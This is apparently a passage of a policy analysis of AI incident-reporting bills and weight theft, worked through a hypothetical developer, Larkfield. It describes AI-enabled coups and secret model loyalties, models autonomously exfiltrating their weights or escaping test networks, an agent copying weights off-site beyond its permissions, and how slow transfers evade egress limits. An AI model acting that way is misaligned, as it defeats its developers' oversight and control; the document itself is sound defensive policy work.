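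A reporting law need not follow *Van Buren*. The Court was interpreting a statute that carries prison sentences, and it worried about criminalising millions of employees who break workplace rules. A duty to notify an agency does not make the employee a criminal. A drafter could provide that copying weights in breach of a written limit is unauthorised, even if the system did not enforce it. Otherwise, a company's lawyer might apply the Court's interpretation and conclude that there was nothing to report.

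### Executives who control the permissions

The engineer's superiors can confirm that she lacked permission, but a chief executive may have no superior except the board. The AI Kill Switch Act, in its sponsor's draft for the U.S. Congress, refers to the authorisation of a "developer or operator". Because a company gives its authorisation through its officers, the chief executive could argue that his own order was the company's authorisation.

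*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three routes by which a small group might use advanced AI to take power. Two involve the leaders of an AI company. They could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion or cyber attacks. They could also train models with secret loyalties, so that a model passes its tests and serves its customers but obeys one person at a critical moment. In the third, a head of government replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him, which may involve no seizure at all. These scenarios assume AI systems broadly more capable than people, but the legal difficulty of deciding whose control is unauthorised does not depend on that assumption.

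Suppose Larkfield's chief executive takes 3,000 of the cluster's 10,000 chips to run an unmonitored copy of the model for his own political campaign. Nothing leaves the building, and no access control stops him. A month later he tells two engineers to add training examples that make the model favour his instructions. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act covers unauthorised modification of weights, but he would say he authorised it. S. 4656 covers changes to more things, including training data, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), safety filters and monitoring systems. It would cover a secret loyalty written into the system prompt, which changes no weights. But it too requires the change to be unauthorised, unless it amounts to "poisoning" or "manipulation", which the bill lists separately.

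SB 53's rule on published security plans refers to "internal or external parties", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The FRONTIER Act's matching clause omits that phrase. The clause still covers insiders on an ordinary reading, but without the phrase a developer could more easily write a plan that deals only with outside hackers.

### Written rules that make a breach visible

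A dispute about whether an executive followed a procedure is much shorter than one about his purpose, which can last for years, as the argument over Linwei Ding's intentions did. In one small example from May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. The company could call the change unauthorised because someone had bypassed its existing review process.

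Dual approval is the most useful rule of this kind. Two people who do not report to each other would have to approve any copy of the weights, any change to the training process and any job above a set size. The system would block these actions without both approvals and keep a record that neither person could alter. Larkfield's chief executive could still order the private campaign, but he would either need a second person's consent or leave a record that he lacked it. This would also help under *Van Buren*, because a system that requires two approvals denies access to anyone who has only one.

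The rule needs an agreed list of who may give approval, and a company should not be able to change that list quickly. The FRONTIER Act would provide a starting point. Large developers would have to file a statement with the Commerce Department naming three contacts and everyone who owns at least 5% of the company if it is private, or 50% if it is public. They would have to renew the statement each year, and by the date ownership of any frontier model is transferred. Operating without a current statement would cost $10,000 a day.

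That register shows who owns the developer, but not who may move its weights. Lawmakers could add the approvers to it and provide that any change takes effect a week after filing. Otherwise an executive could replace a reluctant approver with a friend within a day. The agency should keep the names confidential, because a foreign intelligence service could use them to choose whom to bribe or threaten.

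Dual approval has drawbacks. During a break-in or a fire, a company may have to move weights before it can find a second approver, so the rule needs an emergency exception with a review the next day. Two approvers may also collude, or may fear the chief executive more than the law. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend further checks, including audits for secret loyalties and access to frontier systems for several independent parties.

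Even a clear breach may go unreported if the person responsible runs the company. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to California's Attorney General, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the protection, according to the Assembly committee. A storage administrator who notices the chief executive's private computing jobs might not be protected. She could use the public reporting channels under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, but officials would have to review only developers' reports and could choose whether to review hers.

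### When the taker is a government

A lawful requisition is authorised by a statute or court order, identifies the property, compensates the owner and can be challenged by the owner in court. An unlawful seizure lacks one or more of these features. The two can look identical at first, because officers may present a document in either case.

The United States has seen such a case in the steel industry. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued immediately. Fifty-five days after the order, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave the President that power. The owners got their mills back intact, but a government that held a frontier cluster for that long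 could have copied every model on it.

AGORA's copy of SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. The Assembly committee lists this among the exemptions that legislators added to address opposition. The FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion. It is reasonable because a state should have little role in supervising the armed forces, and the federal government does not need a company's report to learn of its own lawful operations.

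The exclusion limits only the categories that depend on catastrophic risk, and neither text applies it to the clause on weights. If federal officers copied Larkfield's weights without legal authority, the FRONTIER Act would still require Larkfield to report it. But both the exclusion and the word "unauthorized" depend on whether the officers acted lawfully, and neither text names anyone to decide that at the time. Larkfield's report would go to an Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, which held the seized steel mills in 1952.

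The bills offer three possible outside classifiers, each with a weakness.

- State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports under the FRONTIER Act. They could sue a developer that failed to report, though the bill gives them no action against the federal officers. The opt-in also depends on procedures that the Under Secretary "may" write. The July text would bar states from requiring their own reports of stolen weights, so these copies could be all they received. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a summary of 19 November would preserve more protective state laws, but that no new bill text had followed.
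- Congress would hear of some incidents under the AI Incident Reporting Act, as the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran drafted it. The Commerce Secretary would have to inform the holders of ten named posts within 48 hours of a report that presents an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of a supplemental report. Read literally, the clause leaves out other first reports. Eight of the ten posts normally belong to the majority party in their chamber. A Secretary who had taken part in the seizure could also stay silent.
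- A court could hear the developer's complaint under the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's emergency procedure as the exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The rule binds even the President. A restriction imposed on that ground by another route would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington.

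The court is the best of these because it does not depend on the executive branch to inform it. However, the exclusive-means rule covers only actions that officials justify by catastrophic risk. If officials took Larkfield's cluster because the armed forces needed computing power, or because they simply wanted the model, the rule would not apply, and Larkfield would have to argue from general constitutional law, as the steel companies did.

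To avoid requiring a ruling on lawfulness in the first hours, the law could treat a taking by officials as unauthorised, for reporting purposes only, unless they gave the owner a written legal basis within a day. The owner would send its report to the agency and to either a court or congressional leaders of both parties. Officials with a false but well-drafted decree would pass this test, and only a judge could find against them later, but the judge would have their written claim to examine.

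### AI systems as takers

Because no court can punish a model, the bills place every duty on the developer and treat the model's conduct as an event that triggers those duties.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk to include conduct by a model, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had committed it. Nobody has to decide whether the model itself is a criminal, but theft normally requires intent, so someone must still imagine what a person who acted this way would have intended. The test also matters only for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, so it would rarely help with a theft of weights that has not yet harmed anyone.

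The other three bills describe the model's conduct directly. The AI Kill Switch Act lists, as one example of a "loss-of-control scenario", a system that gains access to its own weights without its developer's or operator's authorisation. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers behaviour "suggesting that a model is autonomously attempting to exfiltrate model weights", whether or not the attempt succeeds and whichever model's weights are involved. A separate clause covers a model that tries to gain unauthorised access to "tools, systems, or privileges", which would include one that made itself an administrator of a cluster. S. 4656 counts an autonomous attempt to exfiltrate weights, or to get into systems that contain them, as a form of weight theft.

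Suppose Larkfield tells an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to finish an evaluation by morning. The cluster is full, so the agent copies the weights to a rented server outside the company without permission and runs the evaluation there. This would be an incident under S. 4656 and the AI Incident Reporting Act, subject to their coverage rules. The Kill Switch Act is less clear, because its definition requires the system to pursue a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, and the agent used a forbidden means to pursue the goal Larkfield set. A lawyer could argue that copying the weights was itself an unintended goal, but a statute should not depend on that argument.

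Goals are also hard to prove. A log can show that an agent opened a file, but even the agent's written reasoning may not show why. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" as an incident without defining it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected, in a critique of a proposed federal framework, that loss of control had no agreed evaluation method. A trigger that names an act, such as copying weights without the required approvals, avoids most of this difficulty. It applies to both the helpful agent and a hostile one, and investigators can examine their motives afterwards.

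Because the Kill Switch Act concerns the conduct of AI systems, it also does not cover most seizures by people. If a gang stole Larkfield's weights, the theft alone would not be a covered incident, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could not use the bill's emergency power. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee.

### When an escape begins in a test

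Developers deliberately provoke their models in tests. A test team may put a decoy weights file in a sealed network, tell the model that it faces deletion, and repeat the exercise a thousand times. If the model takes the file in 30 runs, a reporting rule that does not exclude tests could produce 30 reports about an event the testers staged. The rule would also penalise careful developers, since a company that ran no tests would have nothing to report.

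The exclusions for testing differ. The Kill Switch Act covers an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions, but doesn't define "other structured testing". SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude only deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit" it. Their clauses on weights and loss of control have no exclusion, and neither does the definition of an incident in S. 4656.

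The AI Incident Reporting Act has two exclusions. One lets a developer leave out an attempt to deceive people or escape control if three conditions are met: an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour was its only cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. The last condition is awkward because testers run realistic tests to learn what a model would do in deployment, so the exclusion applies less often as tests improve.

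The Act's clause on weights ends with the words "outside of a testing environment", which could describe either where the behaviour happens or where the weights go. On the first reading, the clause leaves out an attempt that starts in a test. On the second, it covers a model that tries to send its weights out of the test network.

OpenAI's models began their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* points out that an identical attack would not appear to trigger the Kill Switch Act's emergency power, although the sponsors had cited the attack as a reason for the bill. Broadband Breakfast adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The sponsors could reply that an environment is no longer "controlled"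 once a model has escaped it, so the red-teaming had ended. That reply would not cover "other structured testing", which does not have to take place in a controlled environment.

The table shows how the texts apply to one case. During a hacking test, a Larkfield model breaks out of the test network, finds the real weights and copies them to a server abroad, but nobody is hurt.

| Text | Would the escape count? | Reason |
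|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | The weights clause has no testing exclusion, but it requires death or injury |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | The weights clause has no testing exclusion |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, if the model is covered | "Evidence that model weights have been exfiltrated" is enough; a failed attempt would be doubtful |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful | It began in structured testing |
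| S. 4656 | Yes, if Larkfield supplies the Department of Defense | The definition has no testing exclusion |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay by a non-lawyer, interprets the FRONTIER Act to mean that any model that breaks out of its test environment has evaded its developer's control, so the developer would have to file a federal report within 72 hours. The essay warns that such reports could be frequent because no networked environment is perfectly sealed.

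A better exclusion would depend on what the model gained access to. Before the test, the developer would list the machines, accounts and files used in it. The law would not cover anything the model did to those, however alarming. The exclusion would end once the model gained access to a machine, account or weights file that was not on the list. The developer would not have to report a model that took the decoy, or a network request that an outside server refused. The exclusion would still rely on the developer to draw up an honest list. A company could exclude nearly everything by listing its whole network, so the law should not allow real frontier weights or other companies' systems on the list.

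### Foreign states and slow attribution

If a foreign intelligence service took Larkfield's weights, its control would clearly be unauthorised, but it would be hard to prove who took them. Intruders work through rented or hijacked machines in other countries, and they can imitate one another. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code resembling North Korean work, but US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Governments may also delay an accusation to protect the source that supports it. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for the 2014 Sony Pictures hack in less than a month, but took about seven months to blame it for the 2017 WannaCry attack and nearly eight to blame Russia for NotPetya.

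After identifying the intruders, investigators still have to establish whether a state is responsible for their actions. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A gang that steals weights and sells them to a ministry a week later may fall into neither group.

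International law then classifies the operation, mostly by its effects. The standard guide is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by experts convened by NATO's cyber-defence centre. The most serious category is an armed attack, which permits self-defence, followed by a use of force, coercive intervention in another state's affairs, and a violation of sovereignty. Governments disagree about the least serious category. The UK's Attorney General argued in 2018 that current law has no separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations, while France stated in 2019 that penetrating its systems can violate its sovereignty.

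On this scale, a state that disabled Larkfield's cluster would probably rank above one that quietly copied the weights. The experts did not consider peacetime spying unlawful in itself, though its methods may be. The copy could be far more dangerous in the long run, but it causes no immediate damage to measure. A trigger that required a "use of force" would therefore have the same fault as the harm qualifier, and attribution would add delay.

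It is simpler to leave the taker out of the definition. The FRONTIER Act's weights clause names no taker, so Larkfield could report on Friday without knowing whether a spy or an employee had taken the file. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a developer reports any "known or suspected threat actor" only as far as it knows at the time, and must provide updates later. S. 4656's clause on weights applies to any taker, but its clause on other sensitive information applies only to foreign adversaries. A supplier that found an intruder in its research code might have to guess the intruder's nationality to decide whether that second clause applied.

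For the first report, Larkfield needs to know only whether the people entitled to approve the transfer did so. A spy who has stolen both approvers' passwords can make the records look correct, but the company can telephone the approvers and ask whether they approved the transfer. Officials need the taker's identity later, for sanctions or a diplomatic protest.

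## Evidence, reporting deadlines and the speed of a theft

By noon on Thursday, Larkfield's security team has telephoned everyone authorised to approve a transfer of weights, and none of them approved one. The company now has 24 hours to tell the national agency. If the engineer started copying at 11 p.m. on Tuesday, 37 hours passed before the reporting period began. If the agency then receives the report at noon on Friday and decides by 6 p.m. to warn other developers, the total delay is 67 hours.

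| Part of the delay | Larkfield's case | How a law can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking to detection | 34 hours, until someone notices the traffic at 9 a.m. on Thursday | Require monitoring and logs |
| Detection to belief | 3 hours | Lower the evidence standard, or define when a company counts as knowing |
| Belief to report | 24 hours | Set a deadline |
| Report to official decision | 6 hours | Give the agency its own deadline and staff on duty |

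A reporting deadline directly shortens only the third part. If Larkfield had reported as soon as it believed the weights were gone, the agency could have decided 43 hours after the copying began instead of 67. On most networks, the engineer would have finished copying long before either time.

### How long copying takes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second moves that in 800 seconds, or about 14 minutes with network overhead. The table excludes overhead and shows how much the transfer time falls if the thief compresses the model to half a byte per parameter, or rises if the thief takes it at two bytes.

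| Speed of the connection | Half a byte per parameter (0.5 TB) | One byte (1 TB) | Two bytes (2 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 7 minutes | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 11 hours | 22 hours | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 4.6 days | 9.3 days | 19 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 46 days | 93 days | 185 days |

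If a thief copies model weights at a gigabit a second or more, no plausible reporting deadline could help anyone stop the transfer. The developer has to slow the transfer for anyone to have time to interrupt it.

A developer can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how much data leaves the network. This is practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A cluster of 10,000 chips that writes 200,000 tokens a second produces about 0.8 megabytes (6.4 megabits) of text a second, assuming four characters per token. Networks add data to each message, and images and video need far more capacity, so a limit for the whole service would have to be well above 10 megabits a second. The servers that store the master copies can have a much lower limit, since they rarely need to send anything outside.

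Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights, partly to notice and block unusual transfers. The European Commission's Code of Practice covers theft in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which gives limits on output rates as an example of how to protect unreleased weights.

With a limit of 100 megabits a second, Larkfield's engineer would have finished at about 9 p.m. on Wednesday, still 12 hours before anyone noticed. With a limit of 10 megabits, she would have sent 15% of the file by Thursday morning and needed almost eight more days, so the security team could have cut the connection before she finished. If the company's leaders were taking the weights and nobody inside would intervene, eight days might be enough for a report to reach an official who could stop them.

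A limit works only on the routes it covers, so it does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. A developer must also make an exception when it moves a model to a new data centre. An administrator may be able to lift the limit, so any change to it should need the same two approvals as copying the weights.

### How long intruders stay hidden

In the intrusions that the Google-owned security company Mandiant investigated in 2024, the median time from entry to detection was 11 days. The median was 10 days when the victim found the intruder itself, 26 when an outsider such as the police told the victim, and 5 when the attacker announced the intrusion, usually with a ransom demand. More than half of the victims first learned of the intrusion from an outsider, counting the attackers.

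These figures measure the time from break-in to detection, so the delay between theft and detection may be shorter. But they probably make detection look better than it is, because they cover only intrusions that somebody found. Spies also tend to stay longer than criminals who want a ransom. In September 2025, Google reported that suspected Chinese spies had gone undetected for an average of 393 days in a campaign against US law firms and technology companies. Linwei Ding did not need to break in, and Google took at least 587 days to discover his first upload.

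RAND's 2024 report on securing weights recommended keeping every copy on a few closely monitored systems. RAND doubted that any developer could yet protect its weights against the most capable states. Weights are at least easier to monitor than techniques, because a developer can list every place where a file should be.

The EU's Code sets out specific measures for using this advantage. To protect unreleased weights, signatories keep a secure register of all devices and locations that store them, set up alerts for copying to any device the company does not manage, and install intrusion-detection tools on all networks and devices. The company did not manage the server abroad, so an alert could have cut Larkfield's 34 hours to minutes, provided someone was on duty at 11 p.m. on a Tuesday.

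Alerts and speed limits depend on each other. The Code's glossary describes outside attackers who are not working for a state as equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. Such a team could wait 93 days for a copy to transfer at 1 megabit a second. A speed limit would only delay the team unless someone was also looking for small, steady transfers.

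### When each deadline starts

The table compares seven texts on timing alone. It assumes the theft counts as an incident under each, although the three state laws would first require death or injury.

| Text | Ordinary deadline | When the period starts | Urgent deadline | Report due if the period starts at noon on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | 24 hours, if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Friday of the week after next |
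| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | The same | Sunday |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | The same | Sunday |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | 5 days for exfiltration of weights | Awareness that the signatory's model was involved | 2 days, if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted | Tuesday |
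| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 72 hours | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 24 hours from discovery of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Sunday |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | 7 days, or less if the Commerce Secretary decides | Knowledge or reasonable belief | "Expedited", with no period stated | Next Thursday |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | 15 days | Awareness of the incident | None | Friday of the week after next |

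The last deadline would take effect only through a rule, which the U.S. Congress text of the Kill Switch bill requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue within 90 days of enactment.

How short a deadline needs to be depends on what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal first among seven dimensions of such a system. If the goal is to learn from past incidents, a 15-day deadline is short enough. California's Office of Emergency Services has to publish anonymised information about incidents only once a year, starting in 2027, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute.

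Fifteen days is too long if the goal is to warn others. Suppose the people behind Larkfield's theft attack a second developer on the following Wednesday. A report that arrives on Sunday or Tuesday could lead to a warning in time, but one that arrives on the next Thursday would be too late. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the 72-hour deadline as one of the RAISE Act's improvements on California's law.

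A short deadline can also slow the response to a theft, because the people who write the report may be the same people trying to remove the intruder. This is a good reason to require very little at first. The Illinois General Assembly's statute requires the report to contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A security team could write that in an hour. Under the EU's Code, the first report covers seven kinds of information, including the chain of events and any recommendations for the authorities, though a signatory may state that it does not yet have some of it.

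The state laws and the FRONTIER Act require officials to review developers' reports, but none of the seven texts sets a deadline for officials to review or act on a report of stolen weights. If Larkfield's report arrived at noon on Sunday and nobody opened it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agency would have added 21 hours to a 72-hour period. A legislature that wants fast warnings should require the agency to have someone on duty at weekends before shortening the developer's deadline further.

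### How sure the reporter must be

The wording that defines when each reporting period starts also sets a standard of evidence, and similar phrases can have different effects. In the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour period starts when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". This test is objective, so if the traffic that Larkfield saw at 9 a.m. on Thursday would have convinced a reasonable security team, the period starts then, even if Larkfield's own team takes until noon to reach that conclusion.

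The AI Incident Reporting Act, in the draft from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, applies when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred. On an ordinary reading, someone at the company must actually hold the belief. A three-hour gap between this test and the objective one would matter little, but the gap could be weeks if an investigator accepted a false explanation, as Google's did when the company detected Ding's upload in December 2023. The company could answer that it had believed its employee if the test were actual belief, whereas under the objective test a court could ask whether the facts were already sufficient.

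The RAISE Act gives a company 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it determines that one has occurred "or" from when it has facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The New York State Senate text does not say which applies if the two moments differ. The sensible reading is whichever comes first, since a company could otherwise delay the deadline by delaying its determination. Illinois avoided this ambiguity by leaving out the determination option.

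"Discovers" in SB 53 and "becomes aware" in the Kill Switch Act are even vaguer. A developer could argue that it has discovered a theft only after confirming it, which may take weeks if the intruder deleted records. Under the EU's Code, a signatory must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to a serious cybersecurity breach, but the five-day deadline runs from when it becomes aware that the model was involved. A signatory that only suspects a theft may therefore have to report but have no clear deadline.

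The FRONTIER Act's 24-hour deadline for urgent reports depends on discovery, while its 72-hour deadline for ordinary reports depends on reasonable belief. A developer that strongly suspects an imminent danger but has not confirmed it could therefore take the full 72 hours. The urgent report also goes to a law enforcement agency, so the Commerce Department might hear nothing for another two days. Drafters could solve both problems by using reasonable belief for both deadlines and sending both reports to the same office. The AI Incident Reporting Act lets the Secretary set the deadline for urgent reports, but the Secretary must require faster reports of any "imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm". A completed theft of a dangerous model might always meet that test, because nobody can recall the stolen copy.

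More serious consequences call for stronger evidence. Before the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order under the Kill Switch Act, she would have to determine that an incident "has occurred". Suspecting that one is about to occur would not be enough. The bill does not specify how certain she must be or what evidence she needs. It sets a lower standard, "evidence of a credible risk", for graduated technical measures that she could require companies to be able to carry out, such as slowing a model down or restricting what it can do.

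### What one alarm proves

A single alarm rarely justifies a reasonable belief that a theft has occurred, although reasonable belief has no fixed probability threshold. Suppose Larkfield's network makes 10,000 outgoing transfers a day, or 3.65 million a year, and one of the year's transfers is a theft. If the monitoring software detects 99% of thefts and wrongly flags one innocent transfer in a thousand, Larkfield would get about 3,650 false alarms a year and, almost certainly, one true one. The chance that any given alarm is the theft would be about 0.03%.

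Better software and a second check both help a great deal. Suppose someone phones the approvers after each alarm, and these calls clear 98% of the innocent transfers but also 5% of the thefts, perhaps because a thief has deceived an approver.

| Method | False alarms a year | Expected true alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 | 3,650 | 0.99 | 0.03% |
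| Software that wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 | 37 | 0.99 | 2.6% |
| The better software and a telephone call | 0.7 | 0.94 | 56% |

These error rates are assumptions. The last row also assumes that the two checks fail independently, but a badly labelled backup might confuse both the software and the approver. The result also depends on how common theft is. If Larkfield suffered one theft in ten years, the last figure would fall from 56% to 11%.

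If ten developers like Larkfield reported every alarm from the weaker software, an agency would receive about 36,500 reports a year, or 100 a day. With the better software it would receive about 375 a year, or roughly one a day, which a small office could read. Adding the telephone call would reduce this to about 17 a year, more than half of them real. The call takes perhaps an hour, so it is worth making before reporting to the agency. Even after the call, an official who ordered a shutdown on that evidence alone would be wrong 44 times in 100.

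The developer need not wait for the call before responding. Cutting off one suspicious transfer does little harm, and the company can restart it if it turns out to be innocent. Larkfield would interrupt an innocent transfer about three times a month with the better software, but ten times a day with the weaker software, which would soon lead staff to look for ways around the system.

Prompt reports also make other companies' alarms more informative. Suppose an agency warns developers that a group is stealing weights, and the warning raises the chance of a theft at Larkfield that week to 10%. An alarm that still stands after the telephone call would then be real about 87% of the time instead of 56%. A security team that had heard of the first theft could reasonably act on evidence it would otherwise have set aside.

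### When a deadline rewards not looking

If a reporting deadline starts when a company learns of a theft, a company that never learns of it cannot miss the deadline. Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force and two developers each have a model stolen. One has good monitoring, finds the theft within a day and sends its report ten days late. It could owe up to $10 million in daily fines. The other has no alerts on its storage, so it never finds out and owes nothing under the reporting clause.

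The incentive is weaker in practice than this comparison suggests, because weights are valuable and a developer wants to know if a rival has them. The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to publish and follow a plan that covers the security of their weights and how they identify incidents, with an independent audit every year. In Illinois, Davis Wright Tremaine notes, the duties on plans and audits begin in 2028, a year after the reporting duty, so during 2027 developers will have to report incidents but not publish how they look for them. Even so, a company choosing how much to spend on monitoring may notice that better monitoring brings more legal duties. Drafters can counter this in several ways.

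**Constructive knowledge.** A law can treat a company as knowing what a reasonably careful company would have known. US medical privacy rules, for example, treat a hospital as having discovered a breach on the first day it knew of it, or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". The hospital is also treated as knowing what its staff know, other than the person who committed the breach. Without that exception, Larkfield's reporting period would have started on Tuesday night, because the engineer knew of the breach she was committing.

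A reporting deadline that runs from when a company should have noticed a theft can backfire. Suppose Larkfield reads its old logs and finds a theft it should have noticed a year earlier. Its report is already a year late. With a fine of up to $1 million a day, it could owe as much as $365 million if it reported, so it would have a strong reason to say nothing. A better law would penalise poor monitoring separately and base the start of the reporting period on the facts the company actually had.

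**Logging duties.** Logs make it harder to claim ignorance of a theft and help investigators date it. Companies have to keep them for longer than intruders usually stay hidden. Google found Ding's uploads in its network history on or after 29 December 2023. If it had kept only 90 days of records, they would have gone back no further than the end of September and missed the main series of uploads, which had ended almost five months earlier. Signatories to the EU's Code agree to keep relevant information about serious incidents for at least five years. According to the Code, such information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company becomes aware of an incident, so companies have to start collecting it beforehand.

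The American texts are weaker on security logs. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Secretary inspect and subpoena a developer's records, but it does not specify which security logs developers must create or how long they must keep them. The FRONTIER Act sets retention periods for audit reports and for passages that developers remove from published documents, but not for logs of access to weights. A useful clause would require developers to log every copy or transfer of the weights and every change to access permissions, and to keep those logs for at least two years on a system that the administrators of the weights cannot alter.

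A company is less likely to delay if the first report can be incomplete. The EU's Code calls for a first report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The AI Incident Reporting Act also allows an incomplete first report and requires supplements. Under the three state laws, a developer "may" file an amended report, so a developer that later found a second model missing might argue that it did not have to report the loss. Supplements should be compulsory, and a company should be able to withdraw a report after a false alarm without penalty.

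**Limits on using reports against the companies that file them.** A company's lawyers will take longer to review a report that could later be used as evidence against the company. Under the EU's Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from journalists and competitors but not from a state's own lawyers. Under the Kill Switch Act, voluntary disclosure of a violation is a factor in setting the penalty. The FRONTIER Act keeps reports confidential but does not bar the government from using them in court.

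The AI Incident Reporting Act has the broadest protection, which extends to documents a developer creates solely to prepare a report. The developer also keeps legal privileges, such as the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice. It remains liable for the underlying conduct if someone can prove that conduct from other evidence, so reporting the conduct does not make it immune.

The drawback is that governments could not use the information to regulate the developer. If Larkfield reported that any of 400 employees could have copied its weights, the Commerce Department could respond to the immediate danger but might be unable to order lasting changes based on the report. A narrower clause would bar fines and lawsuits based on a prompt first report but let officials require the company to fix the weakness it disclosed.

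## Severity levels and fast classification in other fields

Larkfield has 24 hours to report the loss of its weights. A US nuclear plant must be able to classify an emergency within 15 minutes, and a European bank must report a major computer incident within four hours of classifying it. These deadlines are workable because regulators and companies make most of the decision in advance, so the person on duty mainly has to compare instrument readings or logs with a written list.

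### Fifteen minutes at a nuclear plant

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began to lose cooling at about 4 a.m., but its operators did not declare an emergency until nearly 7 a.m. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, introduced much stricter emergency planning the following year. A later rule from the NRC (2011), which partly responded to security issues identified after the attacks of 11 September 2001, made a 15-minute limit on classifying emergencies binding.

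The limit is now in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50*, which requires a plant to be able to "assess, classify, and declare" an emergency within 15 minutes of its operators having indications that it has passed an emergency action level. The NRC describes these levels as observable triggers, set in advance for each site, that place the plant in one of four classes: unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. If the trigger is a certain pressure inside the containment building, for example, an operator who sees that reading does not have to estimate how many people a leak might harm.

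The plant must agree on its first set of action levels with state and local authorities, and the NRC must approve them. The plant and the authorities then review the levels every year, so officials who receive an alert already know what it means.

The rule also bars operators from treating the 15 minutes as a grace period in which to bring the reading back down and avoid a declaration. They may first take urgent action to protect the public, as long as delaying the declaration does not prevent the authorities from doing the same. After declaring an emergency, the plant must be able to notify state and local agencies within another 15 minutes. The warning system should be able to reach the nearby public about 15 minutes after officials decide to use it. The whole sequence can take about 45 minutes, plus the time officials need to decide.

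Rating an accident's severity by its consequences takes much longer than assigning an emergency class, which depends on what operators can see at the time. Japanese regulators provisionally put the Fukushima accident at level 4 of the seven-level International Nuclear Event Scale on 12 March 2011. They raised it to level 5 six days later and to level 7 on 12 April, once they had estimates of how much radioactive material had escaped.

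### An armed attack, step by step

US plants need action levels for hostile action as well as for equipment failures. Plants write their own levels using NRC-endorsed guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body. In the 2012 edition, the security levels depend largely on how far the attackers have got. A credible threat is an unusual event. An attack on the owner's land outside the inner security fence is an alert, and an attack inside that fence is a site area emergency. It becomes a general emergency if staff can no longer control the reactor's basic safety functions, or if spent fuel is damaged or about to be.

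Suppose armed intruders cut through a plant's outer fence at 2 a.m.

| Time | What happens | Latest time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | A guard sees the intruders, and the security force starts its defence plan | – |
| 2:03 | The security shift supervisor tells the control room that an attack is under way | – |
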